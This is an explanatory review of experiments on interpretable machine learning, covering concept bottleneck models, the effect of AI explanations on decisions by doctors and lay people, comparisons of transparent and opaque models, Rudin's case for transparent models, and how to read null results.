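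The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the explanations showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw this in a few diagnoses might not have realised that it was a general problem. A readable list of the model's terms might have made that clearer, but the experiment did not include one.

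No experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have directly tested whether domain experts find more planted faults in a transparent model than in an opaque one. Researchers could build the same faults into two models with matching predictions and randomly assign doctors to inspect one or the other. Doctors with the opaque model would need to be able to try cases on it, as a real reviewer could. The researchers should also count how many sound terms or patterns each doctor wanted to change, because a doctor who deletes every odd-looking curve might remove all the planted faults and still make the model worse.

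## Correcting the concepts a model has detected

A doctor who edits a curve in an additive model changes its predictions for every future patient. Sometimes the model has misread only one case, and the doctor wants to correct that case without changing the model. A concept bottleneck model allows this because it first detects concepts, which are features a person can name, and then calculates its decision from those concepts alone. The user can change a concept and see whether the decision changes.

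### From a photograph to a decision

Suppose a model sorts photographs of skin growths into probable melanomas and harmless growths. A neural network looks at the photograph and detects which of three concepts are present. The model then adds up points (the numbers are invented):

score = 2 × irregular border + 2 × several colours − 3 × waxy surface

Each concept counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not, and a score of 3 or more means a probable melanoma. For one photograph, the model detects all three concepts. The score is 2 + 2 − 3, or 1, so the model classifies the growth as harmless. A dermatologist sees that the waxy shine is a reflection of the camera flash and changes that concept to 0. The score rises to 4, and the model reports a probable melanoma.

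An ordinary points score needs facts that somebody has already recorded, so it can't be applied directly to a photograph. A model that first detects concepts in images or text can then use them in a calculation that people can read. This also helps people find where they disagree with the model. The dermatologist can tell whether the model misread the photograph or gave the wrong weight to what it detected, whereas people adjusting a bike-rental forecast could change only the final number. But the model is only partly transparent, because nobody can read how the neural network detected a waxy surface.

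In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested corrections to a model that used ten concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. However, a computer made these corrections, using the concepts' recorded values. Koh and colleagues wrote that only careful human studies could show that a radiologist and the model do better together than either does alone.

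### Skin growths and blackjack

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people adjust the concepts a model had detected. In their expert study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts and diagnosed about 70% of the photographs correctly. Each concept had a slider, and moving it updated the model's diagnosis. One group also saw heat maps showing which parts of the image contributed to each concept.

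The seven doctors who moved a slider at least once were right 78.6% of the time, and the five who never did were right 78.0% of the time, a difference of less than one diagnosis. Both groups were more accurate than the model, but no doctors worked without it, so they might have done equally well alone.

In the lay study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, the first without a model. The model recommended moves based on concepts, which were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. A move counted as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide, whether or not the player won. Half the players had an accurate model, which recommended the correct move 98.9% of the time in tests. The other half had a model that was correct 81.3% of the time, because the researchers had trained it on aces and sevens with a different design.

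| Share of correct moves | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Recommendation and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders available but not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players who saw the concepts made significantly more correct moves than those who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.042, in a one-sided test for improvement). Using the sliders brought no significant improvement. The last two rows also compare players who chose to use the sliders with those who didn't, and the more engaged players may have been better at blackjack already.

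A fairer comparison is between everyone who had sliders and everyone who saw the concepts without them. With the accurate model, the average for players with sliders must be between 83.8% and 86.6%, below the 91.0% for players who could only read the concepts. With the inaccurate model, the average for players with sliders could be above or below the 81.4% for players without them. Each group had only about 13 people, so neither comparison is strong evidence. Two other groups, which had heat maps as well as sliders, had similar results of 83% to 87%.

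### What people did with the sliders

Two of the doctors made almost 60 of the 93 changes. Furby and colleagues classed 48 changes as error corrections and 45 as feature adjustments, and they interpret the adjustments as uncertainty about a concept or exploration of the model. They counted a change as a correction only if the doctor moved the slider once, nearly all the way to "present" or "absent". A move from 0.3 to 0.8 counted as an adjustment, even though it switches the concept from absent to present and may be a plain correction. The split is therefore only a rough guide to what the doctors intended.

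In the blackjack study, 23 of the 52 people with sliders used them, and they corrected more errors in the inaccurate model, which had more to correct. They made 159 changes to that model, 72 of which were error corrections, and 84 changes to the accurate model, 11 of which were error corrections.

The changes mostly made the concepts more accurate, but they seldom improved the models' decisions, except in the case of the inaccurate blackjack model. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models relied on different concepts from the ones people thought important.

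Doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 82% of the photographs where they didn't move a slider and 66% of those where they did. Furby and colleagues suggest that using the sliders helped doctors trust the model to the right degree, since 66% is close to the model's accuracy of 70%. But doctors may have moved the sliders because they already doubted the diagnosis, and the similar percentages don't show that doctors agreed with the model when it was correct.

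Reported agreement rose to 78% after the changes, but this counts a match with any diagnosis the model gave along the way. There were only two possible diagnoses, so once a change had flipped the output, a doctor was certain to match one of them. Agreement with the model's last diagnosis was still 66%. In the blackjack study, agreement did rise, from 77% with the original recommendation to 83% with the last one, a difference of only four moves out of 60.

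### Why people made fewer changes over time

Doctors moved the sliders less as the session went on. Furby and colleagues think people explore a model at first, learn how it behaves, and then step in only where they need to. The blackjack results give this some support. Over time, players made fewer changes when the model had read the cards correctly, but they kept making around two per move when it had misread them. If they had just been getting tired, they should have made fewer changes in both situations.

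A player can notice a misread card without understanding how the model uses it. People may have kept fixing obvious mistakes but stopped playing with the sliders once the novelty wore off. Furby and colleagues accept that novelty could explain part of the decline.

The evidence from the doctors is weaker. Two people made most of the changes, so the trend largely reflects their habits. In the group without heat maps, changes became rarer and then more common again on later photographs, which fits neither growing understanding nor steady fatigue. The doctors also reported giving little weight to the model's predictions, and a doctor who doesn't plan to use the model's diagnosis has little reason to keep correcting the model, however well she understands it.

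Furby and colleagues used a questionnaire about the explanations. Doctors who had moved sliders gave an average score of 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.67 from doctors who had not. A direct test would be to ask people, early and late in the session, how the model's output would change if a particular concept changed.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Its 705 participants classified either ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten photographs of sparrows as one of two species. The models used a weighted sum of six concepts, such as time pressure in an email or a striped chest on a bird, and classified eight of every ten items correctly. The researchers assigned most participants at random to one of four kinds of help.

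| Help from the model | Emails correct | Sparrows correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who could edit the concepts did no better than people who could only read them, and neither group did significantly better overall than people who saw only the model's answer. But read-only concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes on emails. When the model was wrong, 68% of answers were right with read-only concepts, compared with 55% with the model's answer alone.

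People shown the model's concepts were slightly more accurate than the model, unlike most participants in the apartment and bike experiments. When people sorting sparrows could edit the concepts, they rejected 60% of the model's wrong answers and 11% of its right ones. So for every 100 birds, they corrected 12 errors and made about 9 correct answers wrong.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. In the sparrow study, excluding them raised the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to edit may have been more motivated, but doubt that this explains the whole result, because excluding non-editors did not bring a comparable improvement in the email study.

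Their supplementary figures weaken that argument. Among people sorting emails, excluding those who made no edits raised the odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided people. The remaining people still did not do significantly better than people who saw only the answer, but the gain was about as large as the gain for sparrows. Motivation therefore remains a plausible explanation for both.

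The sparrow study also lost 38% of its participants, mostly because they failed attention checks. Most of those who failed were working without the model's help, which makes the comparison with unaided people less reliable. In the email study, the researchers removed senders' addresses so that people would have few clues beyond the model's concepts. This gave people little chance to make broken-leg corrections.

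### When people change the wrong concept

Participants were better at spotting wrongly detected concepts for sparrows than for emails. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones for sparrows, compared with 22% and 9% for emails. At those rates, if one of the six concepts were wrong, 100 people would fix it 33 times for a sparrow and change a right concept 25 times. For an email, they would fix the wrong concept 22 times and change a right one 45 times.

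Some of those email changes may not have been mistakes, because it is often debatable whether an email has, say, an "operational tone". When two of the researchers checked the concepts, they agreed 90% of the time for the birds but only 74% for the emails. People can hardly correct a concept reliably if careful readers disagree about whether it is present.

Simulated corrections hide this problem because they usually assume the person is always right. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) calls that assumption unrealistic and proposes a model that prompts a person for input only on concepts the person is likely to judge better than the model. This could also help people who never think to use the controls, but the tests used simulated or previously recorded human answers, not people working with the model.

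### What a correct change cannot fix

Correct concepts can still lead to a wrong decision if the final step is wrong. If the formula for skin growths gave too little weight to an irregular border, a dermatologist could confirm every concept and still get the wrong answer. She would have to enter something false to get the right answer from the model. In Bogani and colleagues' tests, the model classified 92.3% of 1,000 emails correctly using the concepts it had detected and about 93% using the annotated ones, so even perfect corrections would have left about 7% misclassified.

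Correcting only some of the mistakes can also make a decision worse. Suppose the skin model wrongly detects both a waxy surface and an irregular border on a harmless growth with several colours. The two mistakes partly cancel out, and the score of 1 gives the right answer. A dermatologist who corrects only the waxy surface raises the score to 4, which causes a false alarm. Correcting the border as well lowers the score to 2, which gives the right answer again.

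A subtler problem is leakage, where a concept's score carries information about something else. Many models score each concept between 0 and 1. In training, the network might learn to raise the "waxy surface" score slightly whenever a growth looks harmless for a reason not on the list of concepts. The extra information makes the model more accurate, but the user sees only a score for waxiness. A dermatologist who corrects that score to 0 or 1 erases the hidden information along with the mistake. Koh and colleagues trained one model with much more emphasis on the final grade than on the concepts, and replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error.

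Developers can limit leakage by training the final step separately on true concept values, as Bogani and colleagues did. This can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models with missing concepts need some leakage, and that it can be harmless if developers also train the model to give good answers when every concept is correct.

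However, users will rarely check every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird-recognition models in this way, with 50 concepts each, and simulated correcting the concepts in many different orders. Correcting all 50 did no harm on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the predictions were at some point worse on average than with no corrections, though usually only slightly. Adding a training penalty for harmful steps reduced the share of such orders to 51.4%.

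Corrections can also do less harm simply because the model responds less to all of them, including helpful ones. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared two training methods for breast-ultrasound models, again with simulated corrections. The method designed around the worst outcome of a correction reduced harm, but in all 21 comparisons it reduced the benefit of corrections by more.

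## Opaque models with explanations as the alternative

In a concept bottleneck model, users can see how the concepts are summed to produce a prediction, but not how the model detects them. Many organisations instead use a fully opaque model and attach a post-hoc explanation to each prediction. A hospital or tax office may therefore be choosing between a transparent model and an opaque one with explanations, and few experiments have compared the two directly.

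### Failing students and undervalued houses

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, made the comparison in two public-policy settings. In one, models predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year of high school, so that schools could offer them tutoring. In the other, models predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least \$645,000, to help the county decide where to send its tax assessors.

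For the first setting, the researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education, and for the second, 168 who worked in property. Each person used one transparent and one opaque model, in random order. The transparent model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula with a cut-off. The opaque model was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Some people saw it with a SHAP chart of each feature's contribution to the prediction, and others without one.

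For each model, participants predicted how it would classify one student or house. They then saw another case with the model's output and named the feature that most influenced the model's output overall.

Transparent and opaque models did not differ significantly on either question. The p-value for predicting the output was 0.296 in both settings. The published statistics imply that 33 people in each setting were right with only one of their two models, 20 with one and 13 with the other. The difference is about 4 percentage points among the 160 people analysed. Each person made only one prediction per model, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

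The averages also hide differences between displays of the same type of model. In the housing setting, people predicted the output best with the opaque model and its SHAP chart, and the transparent decision tree was not significantly worse. The transparent linear formula and the unexplained opaque model both did significantly worse than the tree. In the education setting, people did best with the unexplained opaque model, though none of the other displays differed significantly from the tree.

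The table shows how often people picked the most popular answer to the second question.

| Display | Students: first-year grade | Houses: the house's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78% | 26% |
| Linear formula | 94% | 85% |
| Opaque, no SHAP chart | 87% | 63% |
| Opaque, SHAP chart | 96% | 85% |

The tree did worst in both settings. For houses, people who saw it divided their answers mainly among living area, size above ground and the house's grade. No answer got more than 39% of responses, so at most 39% can have been right. Bell and colleagues found that people often chose the feature at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, even though the instructions told them how important each feature was. The feature at the top of a tree isn't always the most important, because another feature further down can have more effect on the predictions.

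### How opaque was the opaque model?

Everyone in the study, including people with the unexplained opaque model, saw a summary of how much each feature mattered to the model overall. The unexplained display also shaded more important features darker, so the second question partly tested whether people noticed and used information already on the screen. This information also helped with the first question, since anyone who knows that first-year grades matter most can guess that a student with poor ones will probably fail.

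People who work in schools might have guessed that anyway. The experiment on ranking social media posts showed that people can often predict an opaque algorithm when it behaves as they would. Bell and colleagues make a similar point about televisions, which people can use without knowing how they produce a picture. But this helps least when a model does something its user doesn't expect, and the study did not test such cases separately.

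Bell and colleagues think that information overload partly explains their results. In the education setting, 53% of people shown the linear formula found the system confusing, compared with 38% for the opaque model with a SHAP chart, 27% for the tree and 20% for the opaque model alone. Confused people were generally worse at predicting the output. The researchers assigned the displays at random, so the formula probably caused some of the confusion. It is less clear that confusion caused the wrong predictions, because people who are bad at this kind of task may also find it confusing.

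The researchers also suggest that opaque models can be both more accurate and easier to understand. In the housing data, the best opaque model had a precision of 85%, meaning that 85% of the quarter of houses it ranked highest were expensive. The best transparent model reached 78%. But participants used a different opaque model, the random forest, which scored 78%, the same as the decision tree. In the education data, the best models of each type tied at 77%.

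### Skin images and written explanations

Bell and colleagues tested understanding, not decisions. Most experiments on decisions leave out transparent models and compare an opaque model's advice with and without an explanation. *Nature Medicine* published a large experiment of this kind in August 2026. The figures below come from its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports matching figures from the published version.

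In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, while the others also saw either a heat map of the important regions, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a large language model. The table shows how the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

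| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Wrong advice did more harm with a written explanation than with the prediction alone, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.035), but the overall differences between the four displays were not significant.

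Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. They helped overall because the AI was right 83% of the time. If those effects held for a less accurate AI, the explanations would do more harm than good once it was right less than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats all mistakes as equal, although missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Most of the improvement from AI advice was on harmless moles.

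The explanations seldom described features that were not in the image. More often they cited ambiguous ones, such as a slightly uneven shape, as evidence for whatever the AI had predicted. A lay person could check that the mole was uneven but might not know that harmless moles can be uneven too.

### Did expertise protect the physicians?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians gave their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 images of conditions such as Lyme disease and eczema. On the four main conditions, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and the AI's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice made no significant difference with any display. If wrong advice truly had no effect, the overall gain implies that right advice raised accuracy by about 27 points.

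Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's mistakes. But wrong advice can reduce accuracy only if people would otherwise have been right. Each physician saw two or three images with wrong advice, and someone who is right 11.5% of the time would usually get all of them wrong even without the advice. The lay people started at about 70%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy far more.

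Better evidence that expertise matters comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. A larger share of students than physicians were right only on images where the AI was right (p = 0.037). This pattern doesn't measure only deference to the AI, because someone who ignored the AI but found the other images too hard would also show it.

The physicians' accuracy rose least with written explanations, by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. With written explanations, however, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without the AI.

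In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article, Xu suggests that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form an opinion. This is plausible and fits the finding that both groups tended to defer to the AI more when they saw its advice before making their own decision. For physicians, the increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 points, but this figure is very uncertain because the researchers divided 153 physicians among eight versions of the task, with about 19 in each.

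### Screening proposals for a health challenge

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reviewers screened early-stage ideas for MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social benefit. Unlike a diagnosis, their decisions could not be checked against a correct answer. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-experts assessed 48 entries to a 2024 challenge on health equity. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with written reasons.

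*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a conference paper, reports an experiment in which people followed recommendations more often when they came with reasons. The difference was 12 percentage points on subjective criteria. The paper reports that adding reasons did not lead to better decisions than the recommendations alone. It links the extra agreement to how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent they were across criteria.

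People can follow recommendations more often without becoming more accurate if they give up equal numbers of good and bad overrides. The researchers call a correct rejection of a flawed recommendation a productive override. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes their conclusion that written reasons suppress productive overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Reviewers were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, so they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance.

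It is uncertain whether adding reasons to the recommendations cancelled out their benefit, because accounts of the experiment differ. According to the conference paper, people did better with recommendations than on their own, whether or not reasons were given. In the findings Wright reports, only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. In both accounts, adding reasons brought no benefit.

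The expert panel is also an imperfect standard. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded, and an unusual idea that the panel disliked might have been a good one. The competition's organizers may never find out whether a rejected proposal would have worked.

De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, recommend withholding the AI's reasons when people screen ideas. They also suggest asking an AI for the strongest case in favour of an idea before anyone scores it, which might help offset the bias towards rejection.

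### When explanations helped

In some experiments, people made better decisions when they saw explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

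In an experiment with radiology cases, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that physicians were 7.2% more accurate when a language model explained its diagnosis step by step than when it gave no explanation (p = 0.040), and 9.7% more accurate than when it gave a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. The opposite happened with the lay people judging skin images.

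Expertise may account for some of this difference, since a radiologist can compare each step with the scan. But explanations don't always help, even when people find them clear. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) tested explanations based on features, examples or both with 274 people. None improved reliance compared with advice alone. People relied more on wrong advice when the explanation included examples, even though the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to understand.

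Casolin and colleagues discuss an account by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which over-reliance is partly a choice, because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the consequences of accepting a wrong one. In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and that people used explanations more when good performance brought a larger reward. This suggests that an explanation helps most when it makes a wrong answer easier to detect.

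### Heat maps that point to the wrong place

Baer and colleagues varied how accurately an explanation described the model, which the skin and screening experiments did not do. In their experiment, people predicted a simulated AI's decisions about curves. The AI classified each 200-point curve by whether one stretch of 30 points contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had random ups and downs of similar size, and the heat map was supposed to show people where to look.

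For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. At 70%, 21 of the 30 points were correctly marked. The heat maps were otherwise unchanged, so participants could not tell by looking which kind they had. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on another 20 without feedback.

| Share of the heat map in the right place | Correct predictions | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
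|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

By guessing, people would have predicted the AI correctly 50% of the time. At 70%, most of the highlighted region was still right, but people had lost nearly all their ability to predict the AI. Moving to 55% made little further difference, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more. They could not tell whether the step from 100% to 85% mattered. The measured drop of 6.6 points was not statistically significant, but the true drop could have been more than twice as large.

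Many people didn't realise how little they had learned. When the heat maps were 70% correct, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The share was 37% when the heat maps were 55% correct and 59% when they were fully correct. A user with a slightly wrong explanation may therefore see no reason to look for a better one.

The experiment doesn't show how many real explanations are this inaccurate. Real methods may also make different kinds of error, such as scattering importance across irrelevant features, and people might recover from a misplaced heat map more easily when looking at a familiar photograph. The experiment had no group without heat maps, so the scores, which were close to guessing, could mean either that the shifted maps were useless or that they misled people.

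### What carries over to transparent models

A transparent model avoids the problem of the shifted heat maps because it displays the calculation itself. This gives some behavioural support to the argument that post-hoc explanations are risky because they can misrepresent how the model works. A nurse with the hospital's readmission card may misread it or add up the points wrongly, but the rule on the card is the one the hospital uses.

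The 69% for fully correct heat maps is not an estimate for transparent models, because even those heat maps showed only which areas the AI used. Participants had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. A transparent display would have included that rule, and more people would probably have predicted the AI correctly. People can still misread transparent models, as participants in Bell and colleagues' study did with a tree that described the model completely and accurately.

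The persuasive effect of visible reasons is more likely to carry over to transparent models. In three samples, people who saw the apartment-price model's weights stayed closer to its worst predictions, and people followed a points score more than a logically equivalent set of rules. Persuasion also does not seem to require fluent prose, since examples increased reliance on wrong advice in Casolin and colleagues' experiment.

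There is still reason to expect a written explanation to persuade people more than a calculation does. The language model in the skin experiment explained a prediction the AI had already made, so when the AI wrongly predicted melanoma, the explanation gave reasons to suspect melanoma. A points score can show evidence on both sides. In the earlier skin-growth example, a dermatologist could see from the points that the harmless verdict depended on the waxy surface. But people could also see the weak point in the apartment calculation, and many accepted the price anyway.

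The idea that people check answers when checking is easy also applies only in part. Adding up a points score is easy, but it only checks the arithmetic, and the prediction could still be wrong. A display is more likely to help people catch errors if it includes something they can check against the case, such as a concept the model has identified incorrectly. This may be why people were better at resisting wrong advice about emails when they could read the model's concepts.

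Researchers could test these comparisons directly with one transparent model. One group would see only its predictions, a second would also see its calculation, a third a SHAP chart, and a fourth a language model's written explanation. Every group would see the same predictions, including the wrong ones. None of the experiments above did this. Bell and colleagues used different models for their transparent and opaque displays, and the skin and screening experiments had no transparent model.

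## The argument for transparent models in high-stakes decisions

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. This is the best-known argument for transparent models. Experiments with users are relevant to only some of its four main premises, because much of the argument has little to do with how users behave.

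### Rudin's four premises

One premise is that a post-hoc explanation, which is a simpler stand-in for a model, can misdescribe that model. If it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can imitate a model that doesn't.

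Rudin adds that if an explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That goes too far, since people sensibly rely on weather forecasts that are wrong more often. The problem is that users can't tell when an explanation is wrong. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people shown misplaced heat maps could barely predict what the AI would do, yet many thought they understood it.

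Researchers can have the same difficulty. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested explanations by adding up their effects for each feature and checking whether the total reproduced the model's predictions. The best method depended on how strongly the features were related to one another. Some common measures of explanation quality even scored a deliberately damaged explanation better than the intact one.

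Rudin also calls it a myth that accurate models must be opaque. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about a person, but a rule list fitted to data from Broward County, Florida, has similar error rates on that data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin adds that readable models can become more accurate over time. In a project to predict electricity failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions.

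Transparent models are also supposed to be easier to check. The standard example is the pneumonia model's asthma term, and Rudin adds the example of typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 73% with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and 3% with three. This is a good argument for using few features, but not for showing the calculation, because publishing a formula with 130 inputs would not reduce the number of typing errors. It would, however, let a defendant show that a particular error had changed the score.

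The last premise is that users can combine a transparent model with outside knowledge. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and courts expect judges to take that into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves it out, and says they could see this if the model were transparent.

| Premise | How to test it | What user studies contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations can misdescribe an opaque model | Compare the explanation with the model | Whether people notice, and what it costs them |
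| Transparent models are often as accurate | Run both kinds on the same data | Nothing |
| Transparent models are easier to check | Give reviewers models with known faults | Most of the answer |
| Users can add outside knowledge | Give users relevant facts that the model lacks | Nearly all of the answer |

User studies have challenged the premise about outside knowledge more than any other. People using the two-feature apartment model could see that it ignored bedrooms, but they still accepted its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. When Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which features an opaque algorithm used, those people's errors fell by 25%. A court could likewise print "this score ignores the seriousness of the current charge" beside a COMPAS score without changing the model. The judge would then know to make an adjustment but not how large it should be, and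 a list of weights for other features wouldn't determine its size either.

Rudin derives two possible laws from these premises. One would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate transparent model exists. The other would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate transparent ones are. Because the first law applies only when accuracy is equal, transparency needs to bring only some benefit to someone, such as the person using the model, a defendant or an inspector.

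### How to read a null result

Several user studies relevant to this argument found no statistically significant effect, which means their data are compatible with no difference. The 95% confidence interval shows how large a difference the data are also compatible with. It extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured difference.

In the bike-rental experiment, people who saw the model's curves were off by 108.8 bikes on average and people who didn't were off by 115.9, a difference of 7.1. Bohlen and colleagues report how widely individual errors varied in each group (standard deviations of 42.4 and 53.9) and the group sizes (141 and 139), which is enough to calculate the standard error:

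standard error = √(42.4² ÷ 141 + 53.9² ÷ 139) = 5.8 bikes

The interval therefore runs from a reduction in error of about 18.6 bikes with the curves to an increase of about 4.3. A reduction of 18.6 would be well worth having, because it would cut the error by 16% and close about half the gap between the error of people without the curves and the model's error of about 80. Weighting the three adjustment rules equally, to allow for the uneven group sizes, moves the interval to between a reduction of about 21 and an increase of about 2. A useful benefit is therefore quite possible, and a large harm is unlikely.

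The experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. If the true difference were 7.1 bikes, an experiment of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in four. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants for a 95% chance of detecting that effect in their main analysis, and about 2,000 in a simpler comparison of the two groups. Both figures assume that the true effect equals the observed one. The number of participants needed would be far lower if the true benefit were 18 bikes and far higher if it were two.

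The first apartment experiment had a much more informative null result. People with the transparent two-feature model ended up \$155,000 from its predictions on average, against \$151,000 for people with the opaque eight-feature model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report a t-value of 0.67, which is the difference divided by its standard error. The standard error is therefore about \$4,000 ÷ 0.67, or \$6,000, and the interval runs from roughly −\$8,000 to +\$16,000. (The published averages are rounded, so the limits could be off by a few thousand dollars.)

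A negative number means that people followed the transparent model more closely. At best, the transparent display brought people about \$8,000 closer to the model's predictions, on apartments that sold for about \$1.2 million. That is less than 1% of the price, and about 5% of how far people with the opaque model deviated from its predictions. The experiment was also more precise than the researchers had planned. With a standard error of \$6,000, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of \$17,000.

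The apartment experiment nearly rules out a useful effect of transparency on how closely people follow the model in that task. The bike experiment rules out very little, so the two are not equally strong evidence against transparency. The apartment result is also limited because the participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, and the two displays differed in their number of features as well as in transparency.

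To show that transparency makes no practical difference, a researcher should decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter. If that were \$25,000, every difference in the apartment interval would be too small to matter. For bikes, a threshold of 10 would leave the result inconclusive.

### How much could an ideal user gain?

A display can also fail to help because the task leaves no room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring that room before testing anyone. They define a decision problem by the possible outcomes (the patient will or won't be readmitted), the possible actions, a score for each combination of outcome and action, and the information available. They then calculate how well an ideal user would score, meaning someone who knows exactly how often each pattern of information goes with each outcome and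 always takes the action with the best expected score.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 discharged patients will be readmitted, and a hospital wants its nurses to call only those patients (the numbers are invented). A nurse who called nobody would make 80 correct decisions. A nurse who made the best possible use of all the recorded facts might make 88. The facts can therefore add at most 8 correct decisions per 100, however they are displayed.

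If nurses who see only the model's prediction already get 86 right, even a perfect display could add only 2. Detecting that improvement would take more than 4,000 decisions in each group, so a smaller experiment would probably produce a null result however good the display was. If nurses start at 70, a display that raises them to 78 looks like a success, even though they would get more right by calling nobody.

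Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal user who already has the model's inputs and prediction, because the explanation is computed from them. The same reasoning applies to visible weights, so they can help only if real people use the information they have poorly or don't know how it relates to the outcome. Both are plausible. In the apartment pilot, people seem to have used the weights to learn prices per bathroom and per square foot, which an ideal user would have known already.

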